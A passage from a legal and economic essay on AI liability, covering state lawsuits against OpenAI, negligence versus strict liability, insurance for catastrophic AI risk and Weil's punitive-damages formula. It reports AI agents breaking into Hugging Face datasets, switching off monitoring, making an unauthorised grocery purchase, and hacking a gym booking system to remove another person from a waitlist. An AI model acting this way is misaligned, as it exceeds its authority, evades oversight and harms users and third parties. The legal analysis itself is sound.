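The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these.

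The number is weaker evidence of notice than it seems, because only incidents before the attack could have warned OpenAI about it. Bonta writes that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since then, including intrusions into foreign government databases that hold health information. Attacks that came later, or that OpenAI discovered only later, are better evidence that the danger continues, which matters when a state asks a court to end a nuisance.

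The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every misleading statement to the public, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, calculated this way, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

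OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

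The point about other labs could both help and hurt OpenAI. Common practice in an industry is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If every lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

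Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists small incidents at several companies, such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes executives who have predicted catastrophe, to show that the companies know the danger. Such predictions are poor notice of any particular harm, because engineers can't work out from a general warning of catastrophe which systems, such as a library's, need protection.

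But the groups are asking only for court orders governing the companies' future conduct, not for damages. They argue that today's systems already break the law, that future systems will be more capable, and that the risk of harm will grow with capability. A judge deciding whether to restrict the companies might therefore have to assess how well small incidents predict larger ones, which courts can usually avoid when a claim is for past losses.

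Bonta's case is at its earliest stage, with no ruling as of early December. He repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Florida's suit over harm to individuals

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt people. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state named five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants and asked for damages, court orders, surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The ten counts include two of negligence and others of deceptive trade practices, defective products and public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

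The alleged victims include people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint also includes the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after using the chatbot. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Boone writes that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot.

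Florida wants a remedy for the past incidents themselves. Earlier incidents can also serve as notice of later ones, because a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot makes another one foreseeable. Causation is harder to prove, since a troubled teenager or a gunman has many other influences. It is easier to prove in California's case, because the agents left detailed records of what they did to Hugging Face. But the injury there was modest (the company says they accessed five customer datasets), so much of the case concerns what might happen next. A win for Florida would do little to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen a cyberattack.

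### When a malfunction is evidence enough

Proving that a developer was careless is expensive, even with a record of earlier incidents. The developer holds the documents, and few outsiders can interpret them. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent experts used to work for the AI companies, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models.

He proposes that some malfunctions should be enough to take a negligence case to a jury. Normally a judge ends the case if the claimant has no evidence that the developer was careless. Under the proposal, a claimant would have to prove only that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way and that this caused the injury. The jury could then infer that the developer was careless, but it would not have to, and the developer could describe its precautions. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it took reasonable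 care.

Courts can infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The court did not make him prove what the warehouse's staff had done wrong, because barrels rarely fall on people unless someone has been careless.

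Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as a seriously harmful act that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person committed it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot's encouragement of a suicide would meet both definitions, while the Air Canada chatbot's mistake would probably meet neither. The Hugging Face break-in would meet the first, although a claimant with purely financial losses would still have to show that the developer owed a duty of care.

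One objection is that some terrible failures are almost inevitable when a product has a very large number of users. Suppose a careful developer's chatbot encourages a suicide once in 100 million conversations, and a careless developer's does so once in a million. After a billion conversations each, the careful developer will have about 10 such cases and the careless one about 1,000. Both will almost certainly be sued at least once, so the number of similar incidents is much better evidence of whether a developer was careless than a single malfunction, which is weak evidence. This is a good reason to prefer the milder version of the proposal, which still lets the jury hear about the failure rate before it decides.

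Ramakrishnan also acknowledges a drawback: claimants who do not need to prove carelessness have less reason to search a company's records, and such searches have exposed dangerous products in other industries. He expects claimants to keep searching anyway, because evidence of bad conduct tends to increase damages. Adam Raine's family, for instance, has alleged that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

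### Why a company may prefer not to know

A developer that studies its failures creates evidence that it knew about them. Suppose a $1 million investigation would reveal a flaw that engineers can only partly fix. If the company doesn't investigate, ten people are hurt and each wins $5 million, for a total of $50 million. If it does, only five are hurt, but each shows the jury an internal report about the flaw and wins $10 million in punitive damages on top of the $5 million. The company then pays $76 million, including the investigation, even though it halved the number of victims.

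Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If people can download the model, victims of an attack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used, whereas using a model on the company's own servers leaves logs. The riskier release can therefore cost the company less in damages. Strict liability would not remove this problem, because victims would still have to prove that the model caused their loss.

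In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane draws on research into how people understand machines to argue that ordinary users cannot be expected to predict AI failures, because AI systems can fail in ways that no person would. Developers could predict more of these failures with enough testing, but they have the least incentive to do it. Rane notes that companies also try to shift the blame to users. After a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention, but a jury still held the company partly responsible.

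The California suit shows why companies might worry about publishing safety findings. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could switch off monitoring, and its published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyers could reasonably advise against publishing such results. But secrecy also has legal risks, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding details of other incidents. A jury can treat a failure to test as negligence, and good testing can help a company's defence.

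Legislatures could give companies a stronger financial reason to investigate harms. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a company loses a lawsuit over a harm it did not try to discover and disclose. In the example above, any extra award of more than $2.6 million per victim would make the investigation worthwhile. But this remedy applies only after someone has sued successfully, so a company might still gain by hiding a harm that nobody else could trace.

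He also suggests extra damages for companies that fail to hire independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors if a catastrophe follows. Personal liability would get directors' attention, but it might deter cautious people from serving as directors. A further proposal would penalise a developer for omitting a safeguard that a comparable developer uses, if the omission plausibly contributed to a catastrophe. Courts would have to decide which developers are comparable and whether a safeguard designed for one model would have worked on another.

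Rane would instead have courts presume that AI is unpredictable and unsuitable for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut this presumption by publishing full analyses of its model's behaviour and having independent testers examine the model in realistic uses. But the presumption could delay useful systems, such as a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than doctors but whose maker cannot afford all the tests.

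Another option is to keep some safety work out of court. American evidence rules already prevent claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Many courts do not extend this protection to a company's investigation of the accident. Aviation law goes further and bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash from damages suits, though its investigators' factual reports can be used. If a similar rule kept the internal report from the jury in the example, the company would pay $26 million instead of $76 million and would have good reason to investigate. But victims of a company that found a danger and did nothing would lose their best evidence.

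Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully solve the problem, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision. Companies could then no longer choose to remain ignorant of those risks. But the supervisors would need to understand the most advanced models, and most people who understand them work for the companies that build them.

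## When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

A company may understand a risk well and still ignore most of it, because a court cannot collect more than the company owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains how this weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, although it would not build the plant if it had to pay for all the damage. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

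A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court would award. Rich companies can be judgment-proof too if the harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan expects that full compensation for the worst misuse or malfunction of an AI model would bankrupt even the wealthiest developers.

### Three safety regimes and two liability rules

Ramakrishnan thinks the prospect of bankruptcy is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance is 2% if the developer does nothing, and the developer can reduce it by buying one of three safety regimes. He gives the price and risk for each option, and the last two columns of the table below are calculated from those figures.

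| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Firm's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Each expected cost is the price of the regime plus the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by its probability. A catastrophe would cost society $200 billion, but the firm can lose only $5 billion, so under strict liability it buys the basic regime. Upgrading to the comprehensive regime would cost an extra $190 million and prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm, but it would save the firm only $45 million in expected damages.

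Under negligence, if courts require exactly the advanced regime, the firm can avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay. It therefore moves from the basic regime to the advanced one, which halves the chance of catastrophe.

But a court that applied Hand's formula correctly would require the comprehensive regime, because its extra $150 million in safety spending would prevent $800 million of expected harm. The firm would then choose between spending $200 million to comply and keeping the basic regime at a total expected cost of $60 million. It would keep the basic regime and risk bankruptcy.

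Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the firm a "significant rational incentive" to adopt either of the two better regimes, but his own figures don't support this for the comprehensive one. A rule that puts only the firm's own assets at risk cannot make the firm spend $200 million on safety when it can limit its total expected cost to $60 million.

The incentive to buy the advanced regime is real but easily lost, as he partly acknowledges when he says that it depends on how closely courts track the reductions in risk. Suppose the firm thinks a jury would find it careless 90% of the time with the basic regime and 30% of the time with the advanced one. Its expected costs are then $55 million with the basic regime and $57.5 million with the advanced one, so it stays with the basic regime.

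Negligence does have an advantage for richer firms. With these prices and risks, a strictly liable firm would buy the comprehensive regime only if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose. Under negligence, if courts required that regime, a firm would buy it once it had more than $30 billion to lose. This matches Shavell's general result that firms start to take full care at a lower level of wealth under negligence, because full care removes their liability rather than only making it less likely. Firms with too little to lose act negligently and take the same inadequate care as under strict liability.

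Negligence looks better than strict liability when the firm controls the size of a disaster instead of its probability. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the firm if it had chosen the safer release. He adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its managers that good testing offers some protection from bankruptcy, which they couldn't say under strict liability.

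Kim and Koh show in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* that, when people control the size of the harm, it can be best to ban anyone who could not pay for it. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, such a ban would exclude nearly every AI developer.

### Replies from supporters of strict liability

Weil's main reply is that negligence concerns the precautions a firm failed to take, and so misses the decision to build a dangerous system. If a model fails in a way that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, no court can name the precaution the developer should have taken. For example, the comprehensive regime still leaves $200 million of expected harm, and a firm that has paid for the regime owes nothing for that harm under negligence. The firm will therefore release any model it expects to earn more than the $200 million it spent on safety,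 even though the release costs society $400 million in safety spending and expected harm.

Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find it careless to release a product at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that jurors would sympathise with a developer who argued that it could not have foreseen its model's behaviour. He is probably right about a model that has encouraged a child's suicide, but it is less clear that a jury would condemn the release of a useful model because of a 0.1% risk that the best available precautions could not remove.

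But Weil's reply has its own weakness. Under strict liability, the $5 billion firm's expected cost from the remaining risk would be only $5 million, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. So the firm would still release nearly every model it would have released under negligence.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) challenges the economic result. Shavell's model assumes that care takes effort, not money. MacMinn finds that if care costs money, firms take more care under strict liability than under negligence. One reason money might matter is that what a firm near bankruptcy spends on safety would otherwise go to its victims, so safety costs the firm less than the full price. But *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) notes that this effect is less important when accidents are unlikely. In the example above, it would lower the firm's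 expected cost by at most $250,000, which would not change any of its choices.

### Compulsory insurance

Neither rule works well when the firm can lose only $5 billion, so many supporters of strict liability would also require insurance. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and mandatory insurance for certain uses of AI.

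Liability insurance has to be compulsory because judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 in assets who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

An insurance premium makes a firm pay now for harm it might cause later. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the expected liability is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, assuming the insurer charges what it expects to pay out. Insurance also increases the reward for being careful, since cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance.

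If someone sold the AI developer $200 billion of cover at that kind of price, the premium would be $2 billion with the basic regime, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The firm would choose the comprehensive regime under either liability rule. Under strict liability it would also pay the $200 million premium for the remaining risk, so it would not release a model that it expected to earn less than $400 million. Partial cover of a little over $32.5 billion, on top of the firm's own assets, would be enough to make the comprehensive regime its cheapest choice.

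All of this requires the insurer to know how careful the firm is. If the premium is the same whatever the firm does, a fully insured firm gains nothing from safety and may take less care than it would without insurance. Soviet law prohibited liability insurance, apparently because officials feared that it would make people careless. Shavell suggests that insurers can easily check whether a plant has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer of AI could confirm that a developer has run a particular test, but would find it harder to judge whether staff would stop a profitable training run because of a worrying result.

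Shavell also discusses other remedies, all imperfect. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets would keep out some small firms that would be willing and able to pay for the harm they were likely to cause. Making parent companies or shareholders liable helps only if they have money and can control what the firm does. Safety regulation can require precautions directly, but regulators have to know which ones to require. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have nothing else to lose, but they place a considerable burden on society.

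### Why insurers struggle to price catastrophes

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, and the causes are unrelated. It expects 100 claims a year and will almost always receive between 70 and 130. Insurers typically have to hold enough capital to survive a loss that should occur only once in 200 years, which here means about $26 million beyond the expected claims. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, each premium rises from $10,000 to about $10,130.

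Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that costs every one of them $1 million. The expected loss is still $100 million a year. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but in a bad year it owes $10 billion. It needs almost that much capital to survive, and investors' extra 5% raises each customer's premium to about $57,000. Many customers would refuse to pay nearly six times their expected loss. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a case like this is a real possibility.

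Heavy-tailed losses make the problem worse. If the tail is heavy enough, selling more policies increases an insurer's risk of ruin faster than it increases the premiums available to cover that risk.

The data are thin and go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, or increasing eightfold over a one-year policy. Claims can take a year or more to affect prices, so an insurer may be charging for the risks of systems that its customers have already replaced. They also report that insurers priced nuclear accidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s, despite having very few accidents to learn from. But a reactor changes much less from year to year than an AI system does.

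In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out six conditions for an insurable risk. Losses should be random, possible to estimate, independent of one another, limited in size, affordable to cover and not intentional. In their assessment, false statements by a chatbot meet all six. The failure of a model that many customers share violates three, because the losses are correlated, have no clear limit and would cost too much to insure. They found no public product that covers such losses across many insurers' customers at once.

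### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Insurers may already owe money for AI losses they didn't account for when setting premiums. A policy for professional mistakes or cyberattacks, written without AI agents in mind, may cover harm that an agent causes because the policy doesn't exclude it. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" in this way in March 2026.

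Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, issued forms that took effect on 1 January 2026 and let insurers exclude generative AI losses from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion in late 2025 for policies that cover directors, professional services and the management of employee benefits. Leung and colleagues list AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia among the other companies that filed exclusions, though they had to rely on press summaries for some of these. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of the forms that exclude AI.

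Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI failure with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found 461 combinations on which insurers had taken some public position. In 53% of these an insurer claimed to cover the failure, in 27% the position was unclear, and in 20% an exclusion applied. The 53% figure is generous because the researchers counted what insurers said in their marketing rather than what they would have to pay under their contracts.

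The new policies are also small, with limits of up to about $50 million. Under the basic regime, cover of that size would add only $500,000 to the $5 billion developer's expected cost, which is far too little to change its behaviour. Such a policy is much more useful to a business facing a smaller claim, such as one over a price its chatbot misquoted.

An insurance exclusion does not weaken a firm's incentive to be careful, and may strengthen it, because the firm has to pay for more of the loss itself. Victims lose most, because they can then collect only what the firm owns. A sudden withdrawal of cover can also harm businesses unconnected to the original accident. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and major building projects halted because their loans required insurance that nobody would sell.

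### A plan for private cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer individual businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they work together. The plan has eight parts: shared incident data, catastrophe models, safety standards, clear contracts, customer selection, pricing, monitoring, and incident and claims handling. The company behind the paper sells AI insurance and publishes one of the standards the paper discusses, so the paper's optimism deserves some caution.

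Its main idea for pricing is to use tests in place of the missing claims data. An insurer would run a customer's agent through realistic tasks and attacks, then use the scores to set the premium. It would adjust the price for the agent's safeguards, how heavily the customer uses it and what kind of work it does, and add a charge for failures that could affect many customers at once. Repeated tests would also let the insurer see how careful the customer is, which Shavell's argument requires.

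The plan would keep the worst correlated losses out of ordinary policies by excluding failures of the underlying model. Such an exclusion is easy to write into a contract but hard to apply. If an accounting agent invents an invoice, the model may be at fault, or the customer may have given it bad data or confusing instructions. Investigators might have to run the same request through the model on its own, which they could do only if the customer had kept detailed logs.

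Insurers have helped improve safety before. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims to study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that many observers regard the project as a major reason. But an AI catastrophe may happen only once, so insurers may not have thousands of separate accidents to study, as the anaesthetists did.

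Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones. They suggest covering losses beyond that private insurance through a mutual, an insurer that the leading AI developers would own together and use to insure one another. The members would have good reason to inspect each other's safety work, but they would be few and exposed to the same loss of confidence in AI. If five developers promised $10 billion each, a disaster that frightened away customers and investors could leave all five short of money when the payment fell due.

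### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power already combines private insurance, shared liability and state backing. Utilities were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Trout and colleagues describe the present scheme as three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage, and the industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion. The law adjusts the industry's amount for inflation every five years, so the current figure is probably somewhat higher. Each reactor's operator owes a share of this second layer, which it pays only if an accident happens somewhere in the country.

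The industry owes no more than the first two layers combined. The third layer would come from the government, but the act commits Congress only to considering how to compensate the remaining victims, and it sets no amount.

For victims, this is much better than suing a bankrupt utility. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers the regime a success and a model for AI. Clear liability and compulsory insurance gave insurers a reason to study the risks and press operators to reduce them, so insurers acted almost as regulators. Trout does not think this could fully replace government regulation.

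Nuclear plant operators had another reason to be careful, which AI developers may lack. They learned from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island how much they could lose from damage to their own plants. They set up an institute to inspect one another and a mutual insurer that gave discounts for good results, and serious incidents became much rarer. If an AI developer's model helps cause a disaster elsewhere, the developer may not lose any of its own equipment.

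The main objection to Price-Anderson is that the cap subsidises risk. If an accident could cost $200 billion and the industry owes at most $13.5 billion, the public bears about 93% of the loss while the operators keep all the profits. Copying the scheme for AI could even weaken existing incentives. If five developers shared a $13 billion second layer equally, each developer, including the one that caused the disaster, would owe $2.6 billion. The developer with $5 billion would then survive a disaster that could now bankrupt it.

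*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes this objection to state-backed compensation for AI harm in general, and warns that it could start a regulatory race to the bottom. It finds much less support among scholars for fully state-funded schemes, except where governments take part in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. The federal terrorism insurance programme is a cautionary example. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged people to take more risk.

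Supporters of state backing reply that the government will end up paying whatever the law says. No government could credibly refuse to help after a disaster that killed thousands, and companies know this in advance. Supporters therefore think it better to agree the terms beforehand and require payment, security measures and openness in return. Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, but this is weak evidence that the fees matched the risk, because no American reactor accident has come close to the liability cap.

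### Government as insurer of last resort

For years the government calculated the nuclear fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so the fees gave operators no reason to reduce risk except by building smaller plants. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a programme for AI whose fees would depend on the actual risk. Every developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover losses too large, too correlated or too uncertain for private insurers.

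A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. To estimate the probabilities, it would regularly survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. This method asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will answer, then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of experts say that a disaster is likely but the group predicted that only 15% would say so, that answer earns a bonus. The method relies on the tendency of people who hold an opinion to think it more common than other people do. Each expert should therefore expect the others to underestimate how many people share their honest answer, so answering honestly should pay best.

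Developers would still want to understate the danger to keep their fees low. Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and making sure that most of the experts have no stake in the result. The government would also reward whistleblowers and fine developers that colluded.

The fees would help fund safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many contributors. In its standard form, the formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. A project that receives $250,000 from each of four developers ends up with $4 million, three quarters of it from the government, while one that receives $1 million from a single developer gets nothing extra. The formula is meant to encourage research that benefits the whole industry but that no single company wants to fund.

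Unlike ordinary liability, the fee has the advantage that the developer pays it before anything goes wrong, so it can reflect even a disaster that would destroy the courts. For such a disaster, the fee would work as a tax on risk rather than as insurance because, as Trout acknowledges, governments are also judgment-proof when the danger is human extinction.

Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. If the surveyed experts considered only computing power, the fee would have the same fault as the nuclear one, because a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by making the same model safer. For the fee to make the $5 billion firm buy the comprehensive regime, the experts would have to judge each developer's safeguards separately, and developers would have to show them enough to do so.

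Even honest experts can be badly wrong, and this is the harder problem. Trout argues that the survey would draw on more private knowledge than a court or an agency could, but accepts that the method needs more testing. Small differences in the estimated probability of a rare disaster would greatly change the fee. If the experts put the annual chance of a $100 trillion disaster at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the industry's fees would fall from $10 billion a year to $100 million.

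## Extra damages for small harms that reveal a larger risk

A fee on every training run would need a new government programme. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts use punitive damages, which they already award, for much the same purpose. A court cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe afterwards, because the bill would bankrupt the developer or the court would no longer be working. Weil would therefore have courts also charge for the larger risk when an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for and the way it happened shows that the developer was risking something far worse. The full article, which Ramakrishnan cites as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027.

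In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Weil calls harms "practically non-compensable" when courts cannot make a defendant pay for them. These include any disaster too expensive for a plausible insurance policy to cover, such as one that killed a million people.

Weil gives a numerical example using the AI system that manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

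### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one claimant's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes that no court could make anyone pay for. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages, and CT is all the harm expected from the system that could be paid for, so CP/CT is the claimant's share. The last fraction depends on elasticity.

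Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1% chance of a $10 million harm and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm. The expected harm is $100,000 from the smaller risk and $100 million from the larger one. If the larger harm happened, a court could collect almost none of the $1 trillion from the firm. A firm that expects to pay only compensation will therefore ignore about 99.9% of the expected harm.

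Because the small harm is 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, the firm bears the whole risk only if the award for each small harm is a hundredth of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The formula gives the same answer, because CP is $10 million and CT is $100,000, so the award is 100 times N. The award is 1,000 times the compensation. When the firm decides whether to release the system, it faces a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million.

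Weil does not make this adjustment in the drug trial example. A single charge of $2 billion covers the whole risk only if the participants' injuries were certain. If there was a 10% chance that the system would fail in this visible way, the developer's expected payment was $200 million, a tenth of what it was risking. Defining CT as expected harm, as Weil does, would correct the problem, but Weil then suggests estimating it by finding out how much harm the system has done, which would not. The difference matters less for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because it is practically certain to cause some harm the developer must pay for, and the total is fairly predictable.

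### Elasticity

Elasticity measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

A court could multiply the award by the elasticity. At 0.2, the $10 billion in the example would become $2 billion, or 200 times the compensation. That gives the firm the right incentive to prevent the small harm. A precaution that halves the chance of the small harm, from 1% to 0.5%, would save the firm $10 million in expected punitive damages and reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by the same amount. If the award stayed at $10 billion, the firm would save $50 million, so it might spend $40 million on a precaution that does about $10 million of good. But with the lower award, the firm would expect to pay only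 $20 million in total, a fifth of the risk, when it decides whether to release the system at all.

Weil's formula instead divides the elasticity for the claimant's injury (EP) by the average for all the payable harms the system might cause (EA). If there is only one kind of payable harm, the two are equal and the award stays at $10 billion, however weak the link to catastrophe. Suppose instead that the system has a 1% chance of causing each of two $10 million harms: theft by an agent that breaks into bank accounts, with an elasticity of 1, and bad financial advice, with an elasticity of 0.2. The formula awards about $8.3 billion for the theft and $1.7 billion for the advice. The firm's expected payment is still $100 million, but most of it is now for the theft, which has more in common with a catastrophe.

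To avoid rewarding the wrong precautions, juries would have to recalculate the award for each firm's actual level of risk. If the firm with one kind of harm halves the chance of it, and so reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10%, the award for each small harm rises from $10 billion to $18 billion. The expected payment falls from $100 million to $90 million, matching the 10% reduction in risk. The formula therefore rewards a precaution only to the extent that it reduces the total expected harm, as Weil says. But jurors may be reluctant to charge the more careful firm $8 billion more for the same injury.

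### A hiring tool, a carton of eggs and a pilates class

A biased hiring tool fails Weil's test. Checking its recommendations for differences by age or race would reduce the bias but would not make a cyberattack or a pandemic any less likely, so the elasticity is about zero. Software that only ranks job applicants also adds practically nothing to N. The total harm could be very large if a thousand employers use the tool, but courts could order companies to pay for those losses.

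Hiring cases might still justify punitive damages to make up for the victims who never sue, rather than to account for the risk of catastrophe. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should award punitive damages to make up for such victims even if the defendant's behaviour was not egregious.

The unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator is harder to judge. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, the agent spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery when the user, Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler, had asked it only to compare egg prices. Fowler had given Operator his logins for grocery delivery services, and with them access to the credit cards saved there. The agent found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen there while Fowler was away from the computer. OpenAI said that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards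 and that the company was working on stricter confirmation requirements.

The purchase does reveal a risk of larger harms. The Washington Post reporter asks what will happen when such an agent has access to the reporter's work email, thermostat or car. Even then, a large company could pay for most of the possible losses. A reliable confirmation step helps to prevent a catastrophe only if the agent can cause one, and a shopping assistant probably couldn't. Extra damages would make more sense if the same step failed in an agent that controlled part of a power grid.

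The gym case is the best candidate of the three. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) relays the account of Andrew Bird, who asked an agent, OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude, to get him a place in an often over-booked class in Melbourne. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it book classes months earlier than the system normally allowed. It then removed another person from a waitlist, which Bird had not asked it to do.

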